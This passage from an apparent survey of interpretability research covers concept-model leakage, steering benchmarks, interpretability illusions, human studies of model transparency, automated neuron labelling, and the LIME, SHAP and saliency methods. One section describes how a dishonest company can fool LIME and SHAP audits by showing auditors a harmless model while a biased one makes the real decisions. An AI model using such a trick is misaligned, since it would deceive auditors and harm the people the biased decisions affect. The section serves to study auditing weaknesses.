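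He also compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two runs of the model without leakage. This shows that the labelled concepts kept their roles. It doesn't show how much of the prediction they account for, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. A measure of coverage would show that share.

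### Correcting only some of the concepts

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when someone corrects only a few of a model's concepts, since a doctor won't check a hundred for every patient. For instance, suppose a risk score is the sum of two concepts whose true values are 1 and 0. The model predicts 0.4 and 0.6, and the errors cancel to give the correct score of 1. Correcting only the first concept raises the score to 1.6, and correcting the second as well brings it back to 1.

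Espinosa Zarlenga proposed that leakage is harmless if the unlabelled variables contain everything relevant that the concepts lack and each concept's information stays in its own variable. Verghese and colleagues prove that these two conditions aren't enough. They construct cases that meet the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes, yet correcting a concept can make the model's predictions worse by any amount. The correction leaves the unlabelled variables unchanged but can change how the model combines them with the concept, so the error moves elsewhere.

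In their experiments, the penalty Espinosa Zarlenga used reduced the harm from correcting all concepts but didn't reliably prevent harm from correcting only some of them. They added a second penalty for any correction along the way that makes the prediction worse, and the two together substantially reduced the harm without loss of accuracy. But they define harm as an average over all cases, so a model can count as harmless and still make worse predictions for some patients when a doctor corrects it.

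### Side effects and simple baselines

An intervention on one concept should not change the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this in language models by swapping the part of the model's representation that supposedly holds one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, continent or language. If we swap the country of Paris for Japan, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. One score measures whether the intended fact changes, and another measures whether the rest stay the same. A method that overwrites the whole representation gets a perfect score on the first measure but fails the second.

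*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether interpretable features detect and control concepts better than simpler methods do. It used 500 concepts from the labels of published autoencoder features for Gemma 2 and tested two sizes of the model. In the steering tests, a language model gave each output a combined score from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while steering with the autoencoder features scored less than 0.2.

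The best method for detecting concepts was also one of the simplest. It takes the average representation of text that contains the concept, subtracts the average for text that doesn't, and uses the difference as a direction. Its AUC was about 0.94, compared with about 0.70 for the autoencoder features. Linear probes detected concepts almost as well, but their directions were even worse for steering than the autoencoder features were. So a direction that detects a concept well may be nearly useless for steering.

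The autoencoders had a disadvantage because only the other methods learned from labelled examples. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that the choice of features was also at fault. Labels usually describe the text that activates a feature, and few features both respond to a concept and promote it in the output. When they dropped features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. The features can therefore be useful for steering, but a label based on what activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature does.

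### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can't check an explanation of an ordinary network against a known right answer. *Tracr*, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a short program written by a researcher into the weights of a transformer. The program might, for example, compute what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. Because the researcher knows what every part of the resulting network does, they can test whether an interpretability method finds it.

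Tracr's networks are unlike trained ones because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own place. In 2024, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues built more realistic networks for *InterpBench*. They trained ordinary transformers so that swapping a part's value had the same result as swapping the matching variable in a known program, and so that the remaining parts had no effect on the output. The weights resemble those of normal networks, and the mechanism is still known. However, because these networks were trained to respond cleanly to swaps, methods that rely on swapping may perform better on them than they would on ordinary networks.

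The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, combines an InterpBench network with several ordinary language models. The correct circuit is known only for the InterpBench network. On the other models, the benchmark scores methods by how well their circuits preserve the model's behaviour, or by whether swaps have the predicted result. Distributed alignment search was best at locating a given variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Autoencoder features did no better than the layer's raw units.

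Distributed alignment search looks for the direction along which swaps produce the predicted outputs. Researchers must specify the variable in advance, and the method is trained to do almost exactly what the test measures. This overlap makes its success less surprising and raises the question of whether a direction can pass the test without being part of the model's mechanism.

### A swap that works for the wrong reason

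Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that it can in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Their toy network has three hidden units. For an input *x*, the first and third units equal *x*, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals *x*. Only the third unit carries the input to the output, because the first isn't connected to the output and the second never changes.

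Now we run the network on *x* = 1 and swap in the value from *x* = 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. This changes the sum of the two units from 1 to 5 and leaves their difference at 1.

| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on *x* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run on *x* = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| *x* = 1 after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

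The output is 5, the same as if the direction carried *x* to the output, but it doesn't. The first unit normally has no effect on the output, and the swap uses its information to activate a unit that is normally inactive. Swapping either unit alone leaves the output at 1. The swap also sets the second unit to 2, a value that no input produces.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, in both the Mary and John task and factual recall. As a check, they suggest removing the part of the direction that has no connection to later layers and repeating the swap. In the toy network, this leaves only the second unit, and the effect disappears. They don't reject the method, and on the Mary and John task they also found a direction that passed this check, in a place where earlier work had already located the information.

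In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, argue that the definition of an illusion is so broad that the check can reject explanations most people would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in GPT-2 to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but the toy network's arithmetic is still correct. A successful swap shows that researchers can control the output through a direction. To claim that the model itself uses that direction, they also need to show that the direction's active part varies on ordinary inputs and that the swap doesn't depend on activating a part that is normally inactive.

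## Studies with people and audits of single units

A label that passes a swap test may still be useless to a reader. Researchers have tested whether people can tell from a model's parts what it will do by showing people models and measuring how well they predict, follow and correct the models.

### Apartment prices with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, report four experiments with 3,800 people, whom they recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. The simpler version of the model fits on one line:

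price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The other version kept these numbers and added six more inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Each participant saw one version, either with its weights or as a black box that showed only the prediction. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments, so differences between the four groups had to come from how the model was presented.

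In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group estimated prices without any model.

People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, and those who saw the eight-input formula were worst, behind even people who saw no formula. By Lipton's definitions both formulas are decomposable, and anyone could simulate either one with pencil and paper, but eight weights are apparently too many to handle in one's head.

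Understanding the model better didn't help people use it better. People given the two-input formula deviated from the model's predictions about as much as those given the eight-input black box, although they would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model. They said they were slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared in the next experiment. People's stated trust in a model is therefore a poor guide to how they will use it.

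The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which causes errors in the model's predictions. One of them, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The simple formula prices it at 1,516,000 dollars, of which 700,000 comes from the second and third bathrooms. Participants who could see the weight of 350,000 dollars per bathroom had enough information to notice the problem, yet the people who saw a formula corrected the prediction less than those who saw only a black box.

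Results for the other odd apartment, a real one with two bathrooms, were less clear. People who saw a formula made worse estimates of its price, but they didn't stay significantly closer to the model's prediction.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to match the rest of the country, gave nearly the same results.

### Why the formula hid the mistake

For their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people estimate every price before they learned that there was a model. They could then measure the weight of advice,

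|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

which is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. A person who starts at 800,000, sees a prediction of 1,200,000 and settles on 1,000,000 has a weight of 0.5. The average was about the same for the two-input formula and the eight-input black box. But this time, people who saw a formula corrected the odd apartments as well as everyone else did.

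The researchers suggested two reasons why making an estimate first might help. In the earlier experiments, people may have overlooked the odd layout because they were busy with the numbers in the formula. They may also have been anchored by their own guess at the model's prediction. Those who could work through the formula guessed, correctly, that the model would predict a very high price, and adjusted from there. Those with a black box often assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower than its actual prediction, which happened to bring them closer to a sensible price.

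The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and used only the two-input model. Half the participants also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the formula corrected the mistake less than the others when there was no message, but there was no significant difference when the message was shown. Since the effect appeared even without the guessing step, anchoring can't be the whole explanation, and information overload seems more likely.

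These experiments used one linear model, one task and people with no special knowledge of it. They are still a problem for the usual argument that transparency lets people catch errors, because this model is about as transparent as a model can be. But the researchers found the error by reading the formula. They saw that it put an implausibly high value on extra bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartments to exploit this. The doctors and computer scientists in the pneumonia study found the asthma problem in much the same way. Reading a model seems to help people who are looking for faults and have time to look, but it seems to help much less when they have to make one decision after another.

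### Arithmetic and plots

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested simulation more literally. Participants calculated a model's output for a given input, then worked out the output after a small change to that input. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks. People made more mistakes as the number of operations grew. This fits the poor results for the eight-input formula and supports Lipton's view that size matters more than the type of model.

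Experts can misread models too. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) examines how data scientists use two common tools: InterpretML's additive models and SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the inputs. The researchers planted common faults in data, watched 11 data scientists work on it with these tools, and then surveyed another 197. Few participants could correctly describe what the plots showed, and many trusted the tools more than they should have.

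Several of the researchers who ran the study had helped build InterpretML, so they had no obvious reason to make its plots look bad. Their result also limits what we can conclude from the proof for additive models. An age curve can be exact, but a data scientist who mistakes its height for the patient's total risk will still get the wrong answer.

### How researchers label a unit

The inputs of an additive model already have names such as "age" and "asthma", but someone has to study each unit of a neural network (usually called a neuron) and write a label for it. Large models have far too many neurons for people to do this by hand.

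In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to automatically label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, in four steps.

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a lot of text and record how active the neuron is on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 a few passages on which the neuron was most active, and ask for a short label.
3. Give GPT-4 only the label and some new passages, and ask it to predict the neuron's activity on each token.
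4. Compare the predictions with the real activity. The score is close to 1 if they rise and fall together and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The third step is a simulation study with a language model instead of human participants. GPT-4 has to make predictions about text it didn't see when it wrote the label, so it can't do well just by describing the original examples.

According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, GPT-4's labels explained more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 percent. A neuron can fail this test because it has no simple meaning, because GPT-4 wrote a bad label, or because GPT-4 applied a good label badly.

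A label can also score high and still be poor. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL in two ways. If a label is right, the neuron should be active on all the text that the label describes and on no other text. If the model also uses the neuron for that concept, changing the neuron should change what the model does with the concept. Even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts.

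### What the strongest examples hide

Labels based on the strongest examples can be misleading even when every example fits. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens in a sample of text:

| Activity | Number of tokens | Share that are about law |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 100% |
| 5 to 8 | 80 | 60% |
| 1 to 5 | 900 | 10% |

Only 158 of the 1,000 tokens are about law, and they account for roughly 22 percent of the neuron's total activity. Anyone who looks at the top 20 will call this a neuron for legal text, but someone who used that label to predict when the neuron is active would miss most cases.

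Only strong activity may matter to the rest of the network, in which case the label is better than these numbers make it look. Testing this would require an intervention, such as setting all activity below 5 to zero and checking whether the output changes.

The choice of text can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined the same parts of the language model BERT with several collections of text. They found that the sentences that most activated a neuron could share an obvious theme in one collection and a completely different theme in another. They attribute this partly to the collections, each of which covers a narrow slice of English. In a collection of recipes, for example, the top ten sentences for any neuron will be about cooking. They found the same illusion in directions that combine many neurons, not only in single neurons.

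Autoencoder features have had similar problems. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God" but that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection to the label.

A better procedure samples several kinds of text across the neuron's whole range of activity. It should also include text that fits the label but leaves the neuron inactive, because absorption shows up in those cases.

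### People as judges of units and labels

In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people can predict what activates single units in image models. Participants saw some images that strongly activate a unit and some that do the opposite, then chose which of two new images activates the unit more. They gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. Units in larger models, and in models trained on more data, were no easier to predict. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

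This task doesn't require anyone to put a unit's meaning into words, so it avoids bad labels. But its images come from the extremes of the unit's activation, like the top 20 tokens in the table, so doing well on it wouldn't show that people understand the unit's ordinary behaviour.

Guide Labs asked people to rate a sample of the concept names in Atlas, the list from which Steerling-8B learned its labelled concepts. Ratings like these can show that the names make sense to people, but not that the matching variables in Steerling-8B follow those names or are free of leakage. Judging that a name is sensible is also much easier than using it to predict what the model will write.

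### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 4e:55, a well-known neuron in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and other researchers presented it as a clear example of a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts, which they called polysemantic. Superposition became the leading explanation for such neurons.

Cammarata, who had also worked on the GPT-2 XL labels and is now at the company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. He argues that he and others misread this neuron, and that the neurons of modern networks are mostly readable as they are. If he is right, researchers wouldn't need autoencoders to untangle them.

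In Cammarata's new reading, the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face and a car seen from the front at an angle both come to a point. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. The Hindustan Times adds that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. In a revision of 30 October, he clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

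"V shape" is a better label than "cats and cars" because it covers pool tables and bullet trains. The pool table is good evidence for the label if Cammarata used the label to predict that a pool table would activate the neuron, but much weaker evidence if he found it among the neuron's strongest examples and then looked for a label to fit them all.

Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, unintentionally illustrates the danger. To show that a network may have sensible categories that people don't think of, it describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that the link could be that Italy manufactures them. But a clever reader can find a link between almost any five things. Suppose there are 10,000 possible themes and each happens to fit a fifth of all objects. Five objects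 chosen at random will share about three themes (10,000 / 5<sup>5</sup> = 3.2). The chance that any of these also fits five more random objects is about one in a thousand. So a label needs to be tested on cases that its author hasn't seen, as in the OpenAI procedure.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts acquired their meanings through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training. In his main example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might well call them unrelated.

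Recursive generalization is almost the opposite of superposition, because the neuron groups related things. Cammarata helped propose both explanations and now believes that networks rely almost entirely on recursive generalization.

Cammarata gives another example, from a frontier language model, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog thezvi. A neuron was mostly active on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words. This is more convincing than the V shape because he thought of the label before he decoded the text.

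However, a neuron whose meanings share a history isn't necessarily easy to use. A reader who knows how the meanings came together may still be unable to predict when the neuron will be active. Suppose a reader knows that a neuron started with "iy" and generalised from there. That description fits "do it yourself", "home improvement" and "amateur" equally well, so the reader has to check which of these the neuron responds to.

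### Why 1.7 percent and 90 percent aren't comparable

Cammarata supports his argument with new audits of two language models. Together with the OpenAI study, they give three very different numbers.

| Audit | What it counted | Requirement | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All neurons | GPT-4's short label captures more than half of the variance | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
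| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, another 7 percent of poles had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent weren't yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. In many modern language models, each neuron multiplies two numbers, so its activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Positive activity adds the neuron's output direction to the representation, and negative activity subtracts it. One pole can respond to legal text and the other to cooking, in which case an audit of poles counts two clean poles, while an audit of neurons counts one neuron with two unrelated meanings. If 90 percent of poles are clean and the poles of a neuron are independent, both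 are clean in only 81 percent of neurons.

Counting poles can't explain the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent, because both figures are for neurons. A better network can't explain it either, because GPT-2 XL hasn't changed. Sampling error is too small to explain it, at about 4 percentage points either way for 500 neurons. The remaining explanations are better tools and a different requirement.

The requirement makes a big difference. Suppose a neuron is active on a tenth of all tokens, and a label describes exactly those tokens. The neuron's activity is 1 on four fifths of them and 11 on the rest. The label doesn't distinguish between these two groups, so it explains only 34 percent of the variance. This neuron fails the 2023 test, but an auditor would probably say that it has one main meaning.

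The new requirement also depends on judgement, because someone has to decide whether an offshoot is small, whether two meanings are related, and how much weak activity to ignore. Head Topics notes that the Qwen figures depend on the thresholds used. Mowshowitz, who considers the essay an important update, warns that the interpretability figures of 1.7 and 90 percent are not directly comparable. Researchers could learn how much of the rise comes from better tools by writing new labels for GPT-2 XL and scoring them by the 2023 method.

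### Objections and limits

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

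Cammarata partly accepts the point about definitions. He writes that we should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because they are similar from the network's point of view. That may well be true of the network, but the claim that people can read a model one unit at a time depends on whether people see the meanings as similar. If they don't, they have to remember each meaning separately.

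Nanda also objects that neurons work together. In a deliberately silly example reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The problem is the same as with exclusive-or. Even perfect labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL wouldn't tell us what the model does with their combinations. Nanda therefore wants explanations of how neurons connect to form circuits.

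Hyperdimensional quotes Cammarata as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns but now thinks of them "more as control flow", since a neuron often enables or blocks other parts of the network. On this view, a complete label describes both what activates a neuron and what the neuron then does. Cammarata also expects the network to get easier to understand as more neurons are labelled, because each label limits what neighbouring neurons could mean. This is plausible, but still a prediction. Early mistakes could also spread if auditors used wrong labels to interpret nearby neurons.

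He says that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Zimmermann and colleagues found no such trend in image models. The largest models they tested were small by 2026 standards, and language models may differ, so their result doesn't strictly contradict his claim.

Raw units did as well as autoencoder features in the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, which is some independent support for taking the units seriously. The result could mean the units are good, as Cammarata believes, or that the features are bad.

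Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary. He suggests that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels this idea highly speculative. The audit hasn't been peer reviewed, and the technical paper he promised to go with the essay had not yet appeared when IBTimes UK reported on the dispute.

How much the audit shows will depend largely on its baseline. Heap and colleagues found that labels for autoencoder features can score well even on random networks, and the same could happen with neurons. A fair test would mix Qwen's real neurons with neurons from a copy that has random weights and with random directions from the trained model. The auditors would look for one main function in each without knowing where it came from, then predict its activity on new text. If most of the random neurons and directions also passed, the 90 percent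 would be weak evidence that training produces readable neurons.

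## Post-hoc explanations under the same tests

Many popular explanation methods score a finished model's inputs instead of examining its neurons. For a spam filter, they might score each word of an email by how much it contributed to the classification. A faithful score would correctly predict what the model does when someone changes the input, but most of these methods guarantee something weaker.

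### LIME: a simple model around one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple one.

1. List the words in the text. Each word can be on (present) or off (removed).
2. Create many altered texts by switching off random words.
3. Run the model on each altered text *z* and record its output *f*(*z*).
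4. Give each altered text a weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*<sup>2</sup>/*σ*<sup>2</sup>), where *D* is its distance from the original and *σ* sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
5. Choose at most *K* words and fit a linear model *g* that minimises the sum of π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))<sup>2</sup>. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

For images, patches of similar pixels replace the words, and LIME greys them out.

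The goal is local fidelity, which means that *g* behaves like the model near the chosen input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail. If a model calls every sepia photograph "retro", no set of patches can explain why. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it. The program can, however, measure the fit on its samples and warn the user.

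The coefficients also depend on the choice of *σ*. Suppose a model computes *x*<sub>1</sub> AND *x*<sub>2</sub>, the input is (1, 1), and switching an input off sets it to 0. If all four combinations are equally common in the sample, and each switched-off input multiplies a sample's weight by *q*, then each input gets a coefficient of 1/(1 + *q*). The coefficient is 0.5 if all samples count equally, 0.75 if *q* is 1/3, and almost 1 if only the nearest samples count. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns more generally that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

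### SHAP: dividing a prediction among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods produce the same kind of explanation, a constant plus one score for each input that is present. They proposed setting the scores to Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among the members of a team. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's expected output when we know only the inputs in the set *S*. With *M* inputs, the score of input *i* is

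*φ*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that doesn't include *i*. In words, we reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much the expected output changes when input *i* appears, and average over all possible orders.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only these scores have three properties:

- *Local accuracy.* The constant and the scores add up to the model's output.
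- *Missingness.* Absent inputs get a score of zero.
- *Consistency.* If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score doesn't fall.

LIME's usual weights don't guarantee these properties. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights do, so a program can also compute Shapley values by fitting a linear model.

For AND at (1, 1), with independent fair coin flips as the baseline, the expected output starts at 1/4. Revealing *x*<sub>1</sub> raises it to 1/2, and then revealing *x*<sub>2</sub> raises it to 1, so *x*<sub>1</sub> gets 1/4 and *x*<sub>2</sub> gets 1/2. The reverse order swaps these amounts, so each input averages 3/8. In the functional ANOVA, this 3/8 is the 1/4 from the input's own curve plus half of the interaction's 1/4.

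An additive function can get exactly the same scores at (1, 1):

*F*(*x*) = 1/4 + 3/4(*x*<sub>1</sub> − 1/2) + 3/4(*x*<sub>2</sub> − 1/2)

| *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | AND | Additive function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

Both functions average 1/4, and both explanations are 1/4 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 1. If we replace *x*<sub>2</sub> with a coin flip, the additive function's expected output falls by 3/8, which matches the score for *x*<sub>2</sub>, but the expected output of AND falls by 1/2. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell which function produced them. Scores can therefore add up exactly to the output without predicting what happens when an input changes.

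SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's name for this approach) also needs a rule for handling hidden inputs. By definition, *v*(*S*) accounts for how the hidden inputs depend on the known ones, but programs often simplify the calculation by treating the inputs as independent. Suppose the model's output is *x*<sub>1</sub>, and *x*<sub>2</sub> is always a copy of *x*<sub>1</sub>. At (1, 1), the full definition gives each input a score of 1/4, although the model ignores *x*<sub>2</sub>. The simplified version correctly gives *x*<sub>2</sub> a score of 0 and *x*<sub>1</sub> a score of 1/2, but the program has to run the model on inputs like (0, 1), which never occur.

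### Gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes as each input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to explain image classifiers. Near an image *I*<sub>0</sub>, the score *S* of a class is approximately linear:

*S*(*I*) ≈ *w*·*I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*<sub>0</sub>

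A pixel's saliency is the size of its entry in *w*, or the largest of its three entries in a colour image. Where the resulting map is bright, a small change to the pixel would affect the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected bright pixels to show where the object is, and they used the maps in a method they entered in an object-locating contest. The method's error rate was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, but its network had been trained without being told where objects were.

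Gradients can miss important inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input seems irrelevant, although setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image, and moves to *x* in a straight line. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance:

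IG<sub>i</sub> = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> d*α*

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to inputs with identical roles and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the type of method and the path in advance, so they don't show that Integrated Gradients is the only reasonable choice. For example, take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole score to the first number,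 while Shapley values, which average over many paths, split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values each give identical scores to any two networks that compute the same function. This avoids the problem of rotated hidden layers, but it also means the scores can't show how a network arrives at its output.

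### Maps that survive random weights

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, replacing the network's weights with random ones should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on trained image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomizing the weights starting with the layer closest to the output. Heap and colleagues later applied the same idea to autoencoders.

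Maps from plain gradients changed when the network's weights were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even when all the weights were random. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it works back through the ReLUs. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in an image without using the network.

Maps from Integrated Gradients still looked like the original bird after several blocks of layers were given random weights, but the signs of the pixel scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers changed. The bird stays visible partly because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of a bright digit on a black background always shows.

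Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95 percent of the training set. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. Guided backpropagation still produced plausible-looking maps for them, and an analyst judging by eye alone could conceivably have mistaken the Integrated Gradients maps for genuine explanations.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the original test depend on the task. It used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. So failing the original test doesn't show that a method is useless on every task.

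Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map explains the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to an image model designed to be readable. Random weights changed the model's maps considerably, and the paper concluded that the maps show what the model sees. But a map that coloured pixels according to a scrambled copy of the weights would also pass without explaining anything.

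### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs, many of which look nothing like real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. They trained a detector to tell real inputs from altered ones and put it in front of two models:

*e*(*x*) = biased model, if *x* looks real; harmless model, otherwise

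For the COMPAS data on American defendants, the biased model labelled people high-risk if they were African-American and low-risk otherwise. The harmless model used one or two made-up inputs unrelated to race. In the other datasets, the biased model used race for crime rates in communities and sex for German loan applicants.

| | COMPAS | Communities | German loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME put the harmless input first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
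| SHAP didn't put race or sex first, with one harmless input | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP didn't put race first, with two harmless inputs | 67% | 71% | not tested |
| Decisions that matched the biased model (LIME attack) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Decisions that matched the biased model (SHAP attack) | 91% | 75% | 80% |

In one LIME explanation, the attack changed the coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and the coefficient for the made-up input from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool, and fooling it changed up to a quarter of the decisions (last row). A model built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, so an attacker would need to know which method the auditor uses.

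An auditor who could read the program would notice the detector immediately. But Slack and colleagues cite earlier research that found bias is hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, because other inputs can be correlated with race.

### Why the methods disagree

Explanations can conflict even when nobody is cheating. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84 percent said they ran into disagreements between explanation methods in their daily work.

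The product *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, which equals AND when both inputs are bits, shows how this can happen. At (1, 0), three methods give three different answers:

| Method | Score of *x*<sub>1</sub> | Score of *x*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP with fair coin flips | 1/8 | −3/8 |

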